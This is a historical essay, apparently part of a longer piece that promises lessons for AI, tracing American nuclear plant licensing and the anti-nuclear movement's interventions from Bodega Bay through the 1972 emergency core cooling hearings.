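# The American anti-nuclear power movement: licensing hearings, mass protest and what they imply for AI

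## How American nuclear plants were licensed

The American anti-nuclear power movement was a loose collection of local groups, environmental organizations, scientists and lawyers who opposed the country's civilian nuclear power stations from the late 1950s until about 1990. Its members argued technical cases in the government's licensing hearings and in the courts. From 1976, some of them also occupied construction sites and blocked gates, which organizers called direct action. The hearings came first, and much of what the movement did later is hard to understand without knowing what they could and could not decide.

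### Reactors and their leftover heat

A nuclear power station boils water to drive a turbine and generator, much as a coal plant does, but the heat comes from splitting uranium atoms. Each split releases neutrons that split more atoms, and operators keep this chain reaction running at a steady rate. Nearly all American commercial reactors are light-water reactors, which use ordinary water to carry heat away from the fuel and to slow the neutrons so that they split more atoms. The Navy developed the light-water design for submarines (Linda Cohen, *Innovation and Atomic Energy*, 1979).

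Operators can stop the chain reaction within seconds by pushing neutron-absorbing control rods into the fuel, but they can't stop the fuel from producing heat. The fragments of the split atoms are themselves radioactive and give off heat as they decay. The Engineering Library's *Decay Heat* reports that a reactor running at 1,000 megawatts still produces 70 megawatts right after shutdown. That falls to about 2 percent of the earlier power within an hour and 1 percent within a day, then declines slowly over weeks and months. In a large plant that makes 3,000 megawatts of heat, 1 percent is 30 megawatts, according to the nuclear engineer Nick Touran (2011), or roughly the heat of twenty thousand electric kettles. The cooling therefore has to keep working after the reactor is shut down.

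If a reactor core loses its normal cooling water, the fuel's own heat raises its temperature. The fuel pellets are stacked inside thin zirconium metal rods, which stay below 700°F when the reactor runs at full power. *Reactor Core Damage*, a guide from the Union of Concerned Scientists, a science advocacy group, describes how the damage progresses. At 1,500 to 1,800°F, the metal starts to react with the surrounding steam, which adds more heat and produces large amounts of hydrogen. The rods swell and burst, releasing the radioactive gases trapped inside. If the temperature keeps climbing, the fuel melts, which is called a core meltdown. The harm outside the plant depends largely on whether the steel vessel around the fuel and the containment building around the vessel hold. The emergency core cooling system, a set of pumps and tanks, is meant to stop this sequence early by flooding the core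 with water.

### An agency with two jobs

Private companies could not build nuclear plants until 1954, because in 1946 Congress had made atomic energy a near-monopoly of the government, with the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in charge. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 opened the industry to them. The country had no pressing need for the electricity. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–1999* (Walker, 2000), by the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), officials mostly feared that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would get ahead in civilian reactors, and they wanted to show that atomic energy had peaceful uses.

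Congress left the AEC with its weapons work and also told it to promote commercial nuclear power and protect the public from its hazards. Walker, the regulator's own historian, judges that these functions were "in many respects inseparable and incompatible", and that the agency gradually lost the public's trust on safety because it put weapons and promotion first. But in his account, the AEC's staff drew on the best science they had, and the commissioners never promised that accidents could not happen. The commissioners thought safety and growth were equally important but growth was more urgent. One of them, Willard Libby, worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the new industry.

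The licensing process faced its first real test in 1956, when a group of utilities led by Detroit Edison applied to build a fast breeder reactor on Lake Erie, within thirty miles of both Detroit and Toledo. Fast breeders were more complex and less familiar than light-water reactors. The AEC's outside safety advisers told it privately that they had too little information to assure it that the reactor could run there without danger to the public. Before the commission ruled, its chairman, Lewis Strauss, let slip to a congressional committee that he intended to be at the groundbreaking. Another commissioner, Thomas Murray, disclosed the advisers' doubts the next day. The governor of Michigan asked for their report, but the AEC refused to hand it over. On August 2 the commissioners voted three to one to grant the permit, adding the word "conditional". Commissioner Harold Vance, who voted for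 it, conceded that they would not ordinarily grant a permit without being satisfied that the reactor was safe, but said that waiting "might delay a very important program".

Members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which oversaw the AEC for Congress, were furious. Its chairman, Senator Clinton Anderson, had his staff study whether to split the agency in two. They advised against it, chiefly because they doubted that a purely regulatory body could recruit enough qualified people. (Congress eventually did split the AEC, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, took over its regulatory work on January 19, 1975, according to *Atomic Fission* by Wellock and Boyle, 2025.) The staff instead proposed three smaller reforms, which were to write the advisory committee into law, publish its reports on license cases, and hold a public hearing on every reactor application. The AEC opposed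 all three, but Anderson got them through by attaching them to a bill the agency badly wanted.

That bill became the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which dealt with accident insurance. Private insurers would cover up to $60 million per reactor, which was more than any other industry could buy, but everyone agreed it might be far too little. A General Electric manager told Congress that the company would stop work on a plant it was building near Chicago unless the government stepped in. The act added $500 million in government coverage, a figure that Anderson chose "rather arbitrarily", in Walker's words, and capped what victims of one accident could collect from everyone involved at the total of $560 million.

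Opponents objected to the cap, asking why the industry needed it if reactors were as safe as the AEC believed. In 1973 neighbors of two plants that Duke Power was building in the Carolinas sued to have the act struck down, and a trial judge agreed with them. The judge also found a "substantial likelihood" that Duke could not finish and run the plants without the act's protection. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the ruling in 1978. Chief Justice Warren Burger wrote that an accident costing more than the cap was extremely unlikely and that Congress had undertaken to do whatever was needed if one happened. He also noted that victims could draw on a fund without proving anyone at fault, while an ordinary lawsuit might end with a bankrupt utility. Both sides had a point, since the cap subsidized the industry but also made payment for a smaller accident more certain. The same act guaranteed opponents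 a public hearing.

### From application to operating license

A utility needed a construction permit before it built a reactor and an operating license before it loaded fuel. Justice William Rehnquist (1978) described the full licensing process of the 1970s in *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*.

The utility began by filing a preliminary safety analysis report. The report was preliminary because the engineers had not finished the design, and the AEC did not ask them to. After Congress passed the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of what they approve, the utility also filed an environmental report and information for an antitrust review.

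The agency's staff then reviewed the application, examining the site, the number of people living around it, the radioactive releases expected in normal operation, and how the plant would behave in the worst accident they considered credible. Cohen reports that, as of 1978, every application that had won a construction permit had undergone design changes required by the staff. At the same time, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the part-time panel of outside experts that had balked at the Detroit reactor, reviewed the application separately and sent its own report.

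Only then did a three-member licensing board hold a public hearing. In the 1960s a board consisted of a federal hearing examiner and two technical experts. The hearing worked much like a trial, with sworn witnesses and a transcript, and was required for a construction permit even if nobody objected. The board's decision could go to an appeal board, then to the commissioners if they chose to review it, and then to a federal appeals court.

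To get the permit, the utility had to give "reasonable assurance" that it could build and run the plant at that site "without undue risk to the health and safety of the public", but it did not have to settle every safety question first. AEC officials knew this practice was open to dispute, but they saw no other way to license a technology that was still changing. Labor unions, worried for their members near the Detroit reactor, challenged it in a case discussed in *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review. The appeals court sided with the unions and set the permit aside. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in 1961, giving the AEC clear authority to let construction begin before every safety question was settled.

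Construction took six years or more. Toward the end, the utility applied for the operating license, this time with the final design, and the staff and the advisory committee reviewed the plant again. They returned to the questions left open in the first round and checked whether the utility had kept its promises. From 1962 the AEC had to hold a second hearing only if someone asked for one, and the board could limit it to the points in dispute. A plant that passed loaded its fuel and ran tests for about a year before it went to full power.

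### What an intervenor could do

An intervenor was a person, group or government that the licensing board admitted as a party to the case. The 1954 act defined eligibility broadly, as "any person whose interest may be affected". Unions, states, cities, environmental groups and individuals who lived nearby all intervened. In a Minnesota case, an appeal board accepted that people living 30 to 40 miles from a reactor were close enough to intervene.

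A petitioner who lived near a plant still had to name the specific issues to be argued and the basis for each. The Minnesota petitioners wanted to do this after admission, when they could demand documents from the other side. Judge Charles Fahy (1974), in *BPI and James T. Nodland, Petitioners, v. the Atomic Energy Commission*, ruled that the AEC could require the issues first. This was hard on newcomers, who had to say what was wrong with a plant before they could see most of the evidence, but without some such rule a hearing would have had no subject.

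Once admitted to a hearing, an intervenor had most of the tools of a civil lawsuit. The NRC's *Rules of Practice for Domestic Licensing Proceedings and Issuance of Orders*, in the version that applied until 2004, provided for subpoenas, sworn depositions, written questions and the production of documents. Intervenors could call their own experts, cross-examine the utility's experts and appeal if they lost. There were limits on whom they could question. In the case of two reactors at Midland, Michigan, a group called Saginaw sent the advisory committee over 300 written questions and tried to depose its chairman, but the licensing board allowed neither.

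The tools were of little use without lawyers and expert witnesses. Cohen cites one estimate that full participation in a construction permit case cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and many intervenors were neighbors who mostly sat and watched. He describes how the Carolina Environmental Study Group agreed to submit its evidence in writing at a shortened hearing, then asked the board to take "official notice" of some journal articles on radiation. Official notice covers only generally accepted facts, and the board refused, so the group could present none of the evidence it had collected. In another case the same group filed 223 issues, and the board allowed about a dozen.

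The main limit on intervenors was that they could argue that a plant broke the regulations but not, except in very unusual circumstances, that the regulations were too weak. This rule remains in the eCFR, the online text of the federal code. *Consideration of Commission rules and regulations in adjudicatory proceedings* bars anyone from attacking a regulation in a license case "by way of discovery, proof, argument, or other means" unless the agency grants an exception. For example, one regulation allowed releases that would give a member of the public up to 0.5 rem (a unit of radiation dose) a year. An intervenor could not argue that this limit was too high, but could argue that a particular plant was not keeping its releases as low as was reasonably achievable, which another regulation required. Cohen remarks that the line between the two kinds of argument was often blurry, and where people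 disagreed, the agency decided which kind it was.

The AEC could also change which issues a hearing would consider while the case was under way. In 1967 Paul Siegel, a Miami resident, intervened against two reactors at Turkey Point, about 25 miles south of the city, arguing that Cuba might bomb them. The licensing board admitted Siegel and asked the commissioners whether it should consider enemy attack at all. Six days later they answered that it should not, because they had just approved a proposed regulation saying that reactor owners need not design against one. When Siegel tried to cross-examine on the subject, the board upheld objections to his questions. Siegel then asked for a formal public hearing on the new regulation, but the AEC instead let him send in written comments and offered him a talk with an official. Judge Carl McGowan (1968), in *Paul Siegel, Petitioner, v. Atomic Energy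 Commission*, upheld the AEC on every point.

The AEC's reasoning had some merit, since no utility can build a plant to withstand a modern arsenal and defending the country is the military's job. The rule also had a decent general justification, because arguing the same radiation limit afresh at every plant, with a different answer each time, would be wasteful. But it sent the biggest disputes into rulemaking, where opponents usually had far weaker rights. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental law group, tried to raise radioactive waste in the 1971 hearing on the Vermont Yankee plant, but the board excluded the issue. The AEC then took it up in a general proceeding without cross-examination, and Rehnquist's 1978 opinion held that courts could almost never demand more procedure than Congress had.

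In *Nuclear Power Licensing and Regulation* (1972), the law professor Harold Green argued that the whole arrangement was misconceived. By the time a hearing opened, the AEC and the utility were typically allies against the intervenors. In Green's view, the intervenors really wanted to contest whether the benefits of nuclear power justified its risks, which is a political question. They could not get a proper hearing for it in Congress, where a closed group controlled atomic policy, so they took it to licensing boards that had no power to answer it. Green doubted that the result was worth the cost and delay.

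### Why utilities feared delay

Delay was the worst part of licensing for utilities. A company building a power station borrows heavily and pays interest from the start, while the plant earns nothing until it runs. Several referenda were fought over whether utilities could charge customers for unfinished plants. If the plant was late, the company also had to buy the missing electricity or generate it another way, often with more expensive fuel. It had usually signed contracts for labor and deliveries before the permit arrived, and these stayed in force during the delay. New regulations issued during the wait could force a redesign. Cohen adds that unexpected delays were especially costly, since a utility can plan around a long review if it knows how long the review will take.

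The order of the steps made this worse. Marcus Rowden, a lawyer who had just finished a term as NRC chairman, observed in his 1978 article *Licensing of Nuclear Power Plants* that the public hearing was the last step before each approval. By then the utility had committed to a site and a design and was least willing to change either, and opponents had the greatest incentive to use delay. At the operating license stage, the plant was already standing. Rowden wanted Congress to let the public contest sites and standard designs years before any utility applied to build.

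## Local opponents enter the licensing process, 1958–1971

The first people to organize against particular reactor sites mostly did not oppose nuclear power itself. On September 2, 1958, the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), San Francisco's utility, announced that it would build a power station on Bodega Head, a rocky peninsula about fifty miles up the coast that shelters a fishing village. PG&E had not yet decided whether the station would be nuclear. Residents objected that the station would spoil the scenery, hurt the fishing and interfere with marine research. Walker's *Containing the Atom* (1992), the second volume of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's own history, gives the fullest account of the fight.

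### Bodega Bay

PG&E settled on a 325-megawatt reactor in 1961. The California Public Utilities Commission heard the opponents for eight days the following May but still approved the plant's use of the land. Two years later, in its *Order Denying Petition to Rescind Certificate Order* (1964), it refused to reopen the case.

That left the AEC. The main opposition group, the Northern California Association to Preserve Bodega Head and Harbor, had about 800 members. David Pesonen, its organizer, was a recent biology graduate who had left a job at the Sierra Club, a conservation organization, after its leaders objected to his confrontational tactics. "We didn't know much about radiation at the beginning," Pesonen said later. "Our concern was scenery." But the AEC did not consider scenery or land use when judging a site. The association therefore based its case on safety, particularly the danger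 from the San Andreas fault, the source of the 1906 San Francisco earthquake. The edge of the fault zone was about 1,000 feet from the proposed reactor.

In 1973 the AEC wrote a short history of its opponents for a safety report that never got past a final draft. *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 7* (Davis 2019) reprints the first half. The AEC wrote that the Bodega opponents asked for a park, lost, and then "turned to the AEC and the issue of earthquakes". The order of events is right, but the AEC left out that its own rules gave the opponents no way to argue for a park. According to Sonoma Magazine, Joel Hedgpeth, who ran a marine station nearby, began raising the earthquake question as early as 1958, so it was not an afterthought for everyone.

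PG&E started digging before it had a construction permit, which the rules then allowed. In April 1963 Pierre Saint-Amand, a Navy seismologist whom the association had consulted, saw what he called a major fault zone in the pit. PG&E denied that there was one. The association publicized his report that August, and a few days later a government geologist and PG&E's own consultant found a fault running through the site into the bedrock. Nobody could establish whether the fault was still active. The two geologists who studied it for the U.S. Geological Survey thought the ground could break under the plant but was unlikely to. Two Berkeley geologists who had initially disliked the project inspected the site and saw no reasonable objection to it.

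PG&E then proposed to stand the reactor on a bed of special sand, with three feet of clearance on every side, so that the ground could shift without wrecking the building. In October 1964 the AEC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards accepted the design, but the AEC's regulatory staff rejected it because there was no way to test it, and they did not want a large reactor to be "a pioneering construction effort based on unverified engineering principles". The AEC published both reports on October 27. Governor Pat Brown promptly told reporters that the company should go somewhere else, and on October 30 the company withdrew. In its press statement, Pacific Gas and Electric (1964) called the staff's doubt "a minority view" but said that it was enough reason to withdraw. The company had already spent $4 million and dug a hole 73 feet deep.

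Walker concludes that the opponents played an important part in this, but that no one can measure it precisely. They released 1,500 balloons carrying warnings about fallout, and radio stations played songs against PG&E. According to Walker, the association annoyed the AEC staff, but the Geological Survey's findings persuaded them. The Survey, though, belonged to the Interior Department, whose secretary, Stewart Udall, had publicly questioned the site, partly because the association had appealed to him. Pesonen, who had written in 1962 that citizens could not look to the AEC for protection, later sent its director of regulation a letter of apology.

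### Ravenswood

In New York City the difficulty was the number of people near the proposed reactor. On December 10, 1962, Consolidated Edison, the city's electric company, applied to build a 1,000-megawatt reactor, which would have been the largest power reactor in the world, in Queens, about a mile and a half from Central Park. The company wanted to generate power close to its customers because underground transmission lines in the city cost about $3 million a mile.

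The AEC had published a sample calculation of safe distances that put a reactor of this size at least 21.5 miles from the nearest town of more than about 25,000 people. Five million people lived or worked within five miles of the Ravenswood site. Consolidated Edison proposed to make up for the short distance with a containment building seven feet thick, made of concrete and two steel shells, and pumps that would return any leaking gas to the inside. Its chairman, Harland Forbes, said the company could safely build such a plant "in Times Square for that matter".

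In February 1963, 250 to 300 people came through sleet and snow to a meeting in a Queens church, where they applauded every speaker who opposed a nuclear plant proposed for the borough. Leaflets at such meetings read "No Hiroshima in New York". David Lilienthal, a former chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told Congress that he would not dream of living in Queens if the plant were built there. Meanwhile, the AEC staff were running a computer study of possible accidents, which indicated that neighbors could receive more radiation than the siting guidelines permitted even if every safety feature worked as planned.

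The staff apparently told the company, which withdrew on January 3, 1964. Forbes said the company had found cheap hydroelectric power in Canada. A member of the advisory committee noticed that this did not fit the company's earlier argument that bringing power into the city from outside cost too much. Walker thinks the reviewers' private doubts played a major part in the decision and may have settled it.

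Neither case reached a licensing board. The opponents won before they could use the rights intervenors had in a hearing, because the staff had doubts of their own and the utilities did not want to fight them in public. A third early case, over a plant that Los Angeles planned near Malibu, went through long hearings, and the commissioners decided they did not know enough about the site to approve it.

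### Warm water and small doses

For a few years after that, most projects met little resistance, and utilities bought 51 reactors in 1966 and 1967. The AEC's 1973 history suggests that the lack of opposition may have led the industry to think it had done enough to inform the public. Harold Green later estimated that interventions became "more the rule than the exception" from about 1968.

One new complaint was about warm water. A power station condenses its used steam with water from a river, lake or sea and returns that water, usually 10 to 20°F warmer. Nuclear plants wasted more heat than coal plants because they used steam less efficiently. The warm water could harm fish and encourage aquatic plants that made the water smell and taste bad. Cooling towers or ponds would largely solve the problem, but they were expensive and reduced the station's output. The AEC refused to require them because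 the 1954 act gave it authority only over radiation, and the courts agreed. Walker adds that the AEC also feared putting nuclear plants at a disadvantage if coal plants did not face the same rule.

In September 1970, at the hearing on the Shoreham plant on Long Island, the licensing board refused to consider the warm water the plant would discharge, one of the opponents' main objections. The refusal was legally sound, but to opponents it looked like indifference. "We are putting the technology on trial," their lawyer, Irving Like, said in The New Republic's *Somebody Fouled Up*.

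The utilities gave way before the AEC did. They found lawsuits, delays and bad publicity harder to bear than the cost of cooling equipment, and by 1971 most new plants on inland waters included it. Some utilities made these changes in bargains with intervenors. At the Palisades plant on Lake Michigan, fishing and conservation groups opposed the operating license. In 1971 the owner, Consumers Power, agreed to add cooling towers and cut the plant's radioactive liquid releases to almost nothing, and the groups dropped their case. The groups probably got more from the company than a licensing board would have given them, because the AEC had long insisted that it could not order cooling towers.

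The other dispute was over the small amounts of radiation that plants release in normal operation. In May 1969 Minnesota limited a plant under construction there to about 3 percent of the releases that the AEC allowed. Federal courts later ruled that only the federal government could set such limits. That fall, John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, two scientists at the AEC's Livermore laboratory in California, estimated that the federal limit could cause 17,000 additional cancers a year, a figure they later raised to 32,000. They assumed that every American received 0.17 rem a year, the average dose permitted for large populations. With about 200 million Americans, the first estimate works out to one additional cancer for every 2,000 people who each receive one rem.

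The AEC answered that Gofman and Tamplin had extrapolated from the effects of much larger doses, and that the whole country could not receive the dose permitted at a plant's fence. Most radiation specialists agreed that the two scientists had greatly overstated the danger from power plants. In 1968 most plants had released less than 3 percent of the permitted radioactivity in liquids and less than 1 percent in gases. But Gofman and Tamplin were mainly asking why the limit was so high if the plants didn't need it, and the AEC had no good answer. By June 1971 Gofman had gone much further, calling the existing rules "legalized murder". That month the AEC proposed new design targets that cut the permitted releases by a factor of about one hundred.

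The AEC had avoided public debates for years, fearing that a general defense of nuclear power would look like an endorsement of whichever plant was under review. It changed its mind in 1969. At a conference in Vermont that September, an observer counted 130 audience questions in one afternoon, including 42 about radiation, 24 about warm water and 17 about the AEC itself. The AEC's speakers concluded that they had been too technical and had seemed to dodge questions.

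### The Calvert Cliffs ruling

The case that changed licensing most concerned two reactors that Baltimore Gas and Electric was building at Calvert Cliffs, on the Chesapeake Bay in Maryland. Scientists from Johns Hopkins University told the licensing board that tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, would build up in seafood. The board was not convinced and authorized the construction permits in June 1969. The Maryland Academy of Sciences and a commission appointed by the governor each studied the plant later and also expected it to do little harm.

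The National Environmental Policy Act required environmental studies, and the AEC had to decide how that requirement applied to reactor licenses. In 1970 its general counsel warned that a court would probably find the first draft of its rules too weak. The commissioners broadened the rules but still worried about power shortages and delay, and the final version of December 1970 required little of the agency itself.

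The Calvert Cliffs Coordinating Committee, the National Wildlife Federation and the Sierra Club had originally meant to sue over warm water. Their lawyer, Anthony Roisman, was 32 and had helped set up a small public interest firm the year before. He pointed out how much that suit might cost and suggested petitioning the AEC under the new act instead. When the AEC put them off, they sued in the federal appeals court in Washington, where they had a strong legal argument. The AEC's 1973 history, in the half that Davis (2019) reprints in *Nuclear Plant Construction Delay and Cost 8*, quotes a conservationist who complained about a later suit against the agency. He suggested that such cases might be mainly "an expedient and productive endeavor for today's crop of young attorneys".

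On July 23, 1971, the court rejected the AEC's rules on every main point. Judge J. Skelly Wright called the AEC's reading of the act "crabbed" and said that it made "a mockery" of the law. Under the rules, a licensing board would consider environmental questions only if someone in the case raised them. Wright wrote that the AEC could not "sit back, like an umpire" and had to weigh the questions itself. The AEC had also planned to accept other agencies' certificates that a plant met their standards. Wright held that it still had to weigh the remaining harm against the plant's benefits, and that it could demand more than those standards did. The rules exempted every case in which the AEC had announced the hearing before March 4, 1971, fourteen months after the act became law. Wright called the delay "shocking". The AEC had also put off the review of half-built plants until their owners applied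 for operating licenses, when changes would be hardest to make. The court told it to review those plants now and to consider stopping work on them.

The AEC could have asked the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to reverse the decision, but its chances looked poor, and an appeal would have exposed every plant under construction to more lawsuits. Persuading Congress to change the act looked no easier. The agency also had a new chairman, the economist James Schlesinger, who wanted to repair its reputation with environmentalists. On August 26 it announced that it would not appeal. That October, Schlesinger told an industry meeting in Florida that the AEC would be a "referee" and would no longer fight the industry's political battles.

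### A standstill, and reviews that were already slowing

The ruling affected 60 cases involving 83 reactors. Harold Price, the AEC's director of regulation, hoped that 60 more staff could limit the delay to six months. Instead, reactor licensing stopped for about 18 months, according to a 1978 history quoted in Benson's *Splitting the Uranium Triangle* (2022). AEC staff now had to write their own environmental assessment of each plant, including its likely accidents. They sorted accidents into nine classes by severity and left out the ninth, the worst, as too improbable to discuss.

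Consolidated Edison complained that its nearly finished Indian Point 2 reactor would sit idle while older, dirtier plants ran in its place. In June 1972 Congress gave the AEC about a year in which it could issue temporary operating licenses without environmental reviews. Walker judges that the AEC blundered and that full compliance from the start would have caused less disruption. The Army Corps of Engineers, whose purpose was also largely to build things, had accepted the National Environmental Policy Act much more readily. The two Calvert Cliffs reactors eventually got operating licenses.

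Cohen's figures show that reviews were slowing before the ruling, which is often given as the reason permits took so long in the 1970s.

| Year of application | Average months to a construction permit |
|---|---|
| 1966 | 13 |
| 1967 | 13 |
| 1968 | 23 |
| 1969 | 28.4 |
| 1970 | 37.7 |
| 1971 | 34.5 |
| 1972 | 24.2 |
| 1973 | 26.8 |

Utilities that applied in 1968 waited ten months longer for their permits than those that applied a year earlier, though they typically had them before the court ruled. The AEC had too few staff. Between 1965 and 1970 its licensing and inspection caseload grew by about 600 percent, while its regulatory staff grew by about 50 percent. The new plants were also much larger than any in operation, and the applications were usually incomplete. Peter Morris, a senior AEC official, told the industry in 1967 that he could approve a perfect, uncontested application within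 seven months, but that the agency had never received a perfect one. More cases were also contested, but Cohen, who later studied the objections individually, blamed most of the delay on the staff's own safety concerns.

Benson divides the permits by the date of the ruling. Reviews that ended before it averaged 14 months, those under way at the time averaged 40, and those that began afterwards averaged 33. The grouping exaggerates the increase somewhat, because an application from 1970 could fall in the first group only if its review was quick. But the ruling probably caused some of the increase, since later applicants, who knew what to prepare, waited less than those whose reviews were already under way. Operating license reviews averaged 21 months before the ruling and 46 for those under way at the time. They kept getting longer through the 1970s, even after the AEC had worked out how to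 do the environmental statements, so the new paperwork can't fully explain the increase.

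## The emergency cooling hearings and the record of intervention, 1972–1978

The safety question that gave the AEC the most trouble in the early 1970s was whether the emergency core cooling system would work. Doubts about the system became the anti-nuclear movement's main technical argument, and the AEC's hearings on it ran for a year and a half.

### Why so much depended on emergency cooling

Until the mid-1960s the AEC counted on the containment building to hold even if the core melted. In the summer of 1966, members of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards began to doubt this while reviewing two large reactors, Dresden 3 in Illinois and Indian Point 2 in New York. The molten core of a reactor that size might burn through the steel vessel and then breach the containment. The problem became known as the China syndrome, after engineers' joke that the core would keep going to China.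 Neither reactor's manufacturer had a sure way to stop a melted core, so both offered better emergency cooling instead.

The committee approved the two plants but drafted a strongly worded letter urging the AEC to study how a reactor could survive a meltdown and to make emergency cooling more reliable. According to Walker's history for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the commissioners asked the committee that September not to send it. Glenn Seaborg, the AEC's chairman, feared that the letter would hurt the industry, and Indian Point 2 already had some local opponents. Some committee members protested, but the committee gave way when Seaborg promised a task force.

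The task force agreed with the industry that emergency cooling should be made so dependable that nobody would need to plan for a meltdown. The AEC moved its research money from the behavior of molten cores to tests of emergency cooling. As a result, according to Alvin Weinberg, who directed the AEC's Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, experts could no longer claim that even the worst accident would harm nobody outside the plant and had to argue that such an accident was extremely unlikely (quoted in Wellock, 2021, *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*).

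The accident that designers worried about begins when one of the largest pipes breaks. The cooling water is under great pressure, and much of it turns to steam and escapes. The chain reaction stops because the water that slowed the neutrons is gone, but the fuel is still hot, and the emergency system has about a minute to refill the core. It might fail because the escaping steam carries the new water away, because the fuel rods swell and block the channels between them, or because the rods' metal becomes so brittle that the cold water shatters it.

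In November and December 1970, engineers at the AEC's testing station in Idaho tested emergency cooling after a break in a small model. The steam swept the emergency water out through the break. The model was too small and crude to show what a real reactor would do. But this was the first experimental check of the computer programs, and they had failed to predict the result. Designers had relied on programs of that kind for nearly every estimate of how emergency cooling would perform.

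### Ford, Kendall and the interim limits

*Challenging the Atomic Energy Commission on Nuclear Reactor Safety* (Primack and von Hippel, 1974) is the fullest account of what followed. It openly favors the challengers, though much of it comes from the hearing transcripts.

Daniel Ford earned an economics degree at Harvard in 1970 and was working there on the costs of generating electricity. In spring 1971 he noticed an official announcement that the public had thirty days to ask for a hearing on the Pilgrim reactor at Plymouth, Massachusetts. No newspaper had mentioned it. A reporter sent Ford to the Union of Concerned Scientists, which scientists at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had formed in 1969, mainly to oppose military misuses of technology. The group filed its petition hours before the deadline. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who had advised the Defense Department,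 became its chief technical expert. He later admitted that he had started out unsure how the two main types of American reactor differed.

The group learned of the Idaho tests from a Chicago organization that was backing interventions around Lake Michigan. It held a press conference in July 1971, and the NBC and CBS evening news carried the story. Ford, Kendall and two colleagues had scaled up a 1957 AEC accident study to fit the newer, larger reactors. They wrote that a large release could kill people up to 75 miles downwind on a night with a light wind and a layer of warm air holding the radioactive cloud near the ground.

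The AEC had already published interim limits, on June 29, that every light-water reactor had to meet. The D.C. Circuit's opinion in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. Atomic Energy Commission* (1974) reprints them. During the accident, the metal around the fuel could not exceed 2,300°F, and no more than 1 percent of it could react with water or steam. The core had to keep a shape that water could still cool, and the cooling had to continue for as long as the fuel gave off dangerous heat. The limits applied to results that a utility calculated with a computer model the AEC accepted, and every reactor then running or awaiting a license could meet them.

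In October the Union of Concerned Scientists published its objections that the models were simplified and that almost no experiments supported them. The models also assumed that the core would keep its shape, but in tests at Oak Ridge fuel rods had swelled, buckled and burst hundreds of degrees below the permitted 2,300°F. Kendall calculated from the Oak Ridge data that about 85 percent of the rods could block most or all of the channels around them. When Kendall, Ford and James MacKenzie, another physicist in the group, visited Oak Ridge that November, its scientists largely agreed with them. A senior manager at the laboratory reported to the AEC that Kendall had used the data properly, "within the limits of its accuracy". The AEC had canceled funding for the fuel rod experiments in June, soon after the unfavorable results began to appear.

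### What cross-examination brought out

By this time local intervenors were raising emergency cooling at one reactor after another. On November 26, 1971, the AEC announced a single national hearing that would settle the matter for every plant. In December the licensing board for Indian Point 2, where Ford had questioned witnesses, told the AEC that it had serious doubts about the interim limits.

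The hearing opened in January 1972. The AEC's staff, the four reactor manufacturers, several utilities and three states took part, along with a coalition of about sixty citizen groups called the Consolidated National Intervenors. Benson puts the record at more than 20,000 pages of testimony and 30,000 of supporting documents. The intervenors could cross-examine witnesses, but the AEC would not let them subpoena documents or people, as they could have in a license case. Their lawyer was Myron Cherry of Chicago. Ford asked many of the technical questions, after industry lawyers objected that he had never studied physics in college and one board member called him an "instant expert".

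Cherry threatened to sue for the AEC's internal papers, and the commissioners released most of them. One was a memorandum of June 1, 1971, by Morris Rosen, who ran the AEC branch that analyzed reactor systems, and his deputy Robert Colmar. In it they told the AEC that the computer results were too uncertain to use for licensing reactors. Colmar testified that the interim limits were "a triumph of hope over reason" and that reactors should run at reduced power until better experiments were available. By then the AEC had moved Rosen to an advisory post.

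Norman Lauben, a member of the task force that wrote the limits, was reluctant to speak against them. When Cherry asked whether anyone on the task force could not personally support its testimony, Lauben raised his hand. He explained that if one value in the models was off by 20 percent, which other witnesses thought possible, a system that met the limits might still fail to prevent a core meltdown. Stephen Hanauer, the head of the task force, disagreed, but when asked which of them understood that part of the problem better, he said Lauben did.

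Philip Rittenhouse, the Oak Ridge metallurgist whose fuel rod tests the AEC had stopped, submitted bland written testimony but was sharply critical when questioned. He said that many colleagues shared his concerns and, when pressed, read out 28 names.

Curtis Haire, who managed the Idaho safety program, testified that the AEC had made his laboratory cut nearly all discussion of what the failed tests might mean for real reactors. Haire thought officials wanted to avoid questions from the public. Milton Shaw, who ran both reactor development and safety research for the AEC, agreed that his office censored the reports in that sense, and said reports should contain facts, not speculation. Shaw had testified that the limits were cautious enough. But he could not tell Ford whether an important formula behind the limits described steady or changing conditions, or name any document he had consulted.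 Haire later lost his post, though his employer denied this was a reprisal.

Kendall defended the group's 300 pages of testimony for nearly two weeks in August 1972. A lawyer for Westinghouse, the largest American reactor manufacturer, promised to test him on 24 technical subjects, gave up after two of them, and then asked whether anybody knew more about emergency cooling than Kendall and Ford did. Kendall said that the Oak Ridge engineers knew far more and that the problem was that "they are not heard". The intervenors had made public a disagreement that the AEC had kept inside its own laboratories and offices, though they had contributed little new physics.

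When the Union of Concerned Scientists challenged the Pilgrim license in court, the judges noted that the dissenting AEC staff and Oak Ridge witnesses disagreed among themselves about whether 2,300°F was too high and what limit would be better. The AEC had admitted when it issued the interim limits that it lacked definitive experiments, and said that it made up for this with cautious assumptions. Tests on a larger reactor in Idaho, beginning in late 1978, supported the AEC on the basic point. Emergency water reached the core after simulated pipe breaks, and the fuel stayed well below the permitted temperature. These results were not available in 1972, when the AEC was licensing reactors one after another.

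### The final rule and the end of the AEC

In the autumn of 1972, before the hearing had finished, the AEC told licensing boards to leave emergency cooling aside and go on with seventeen new plants. Pilgrim had received its operating license that September. The Union of Concerned Scientists had filed 31 safety objections to it. The board rejected 17, the group dropped three, and the board heard one. The board treated the other ten as attacks on the AEC's own rules and declined to consider them when the national hearing was announced. The appeals court upheld the license in 1974. The judges reasoned that if intervenors could stop licensing whenever a rule was under review, they could impose a moratorium by themselves.

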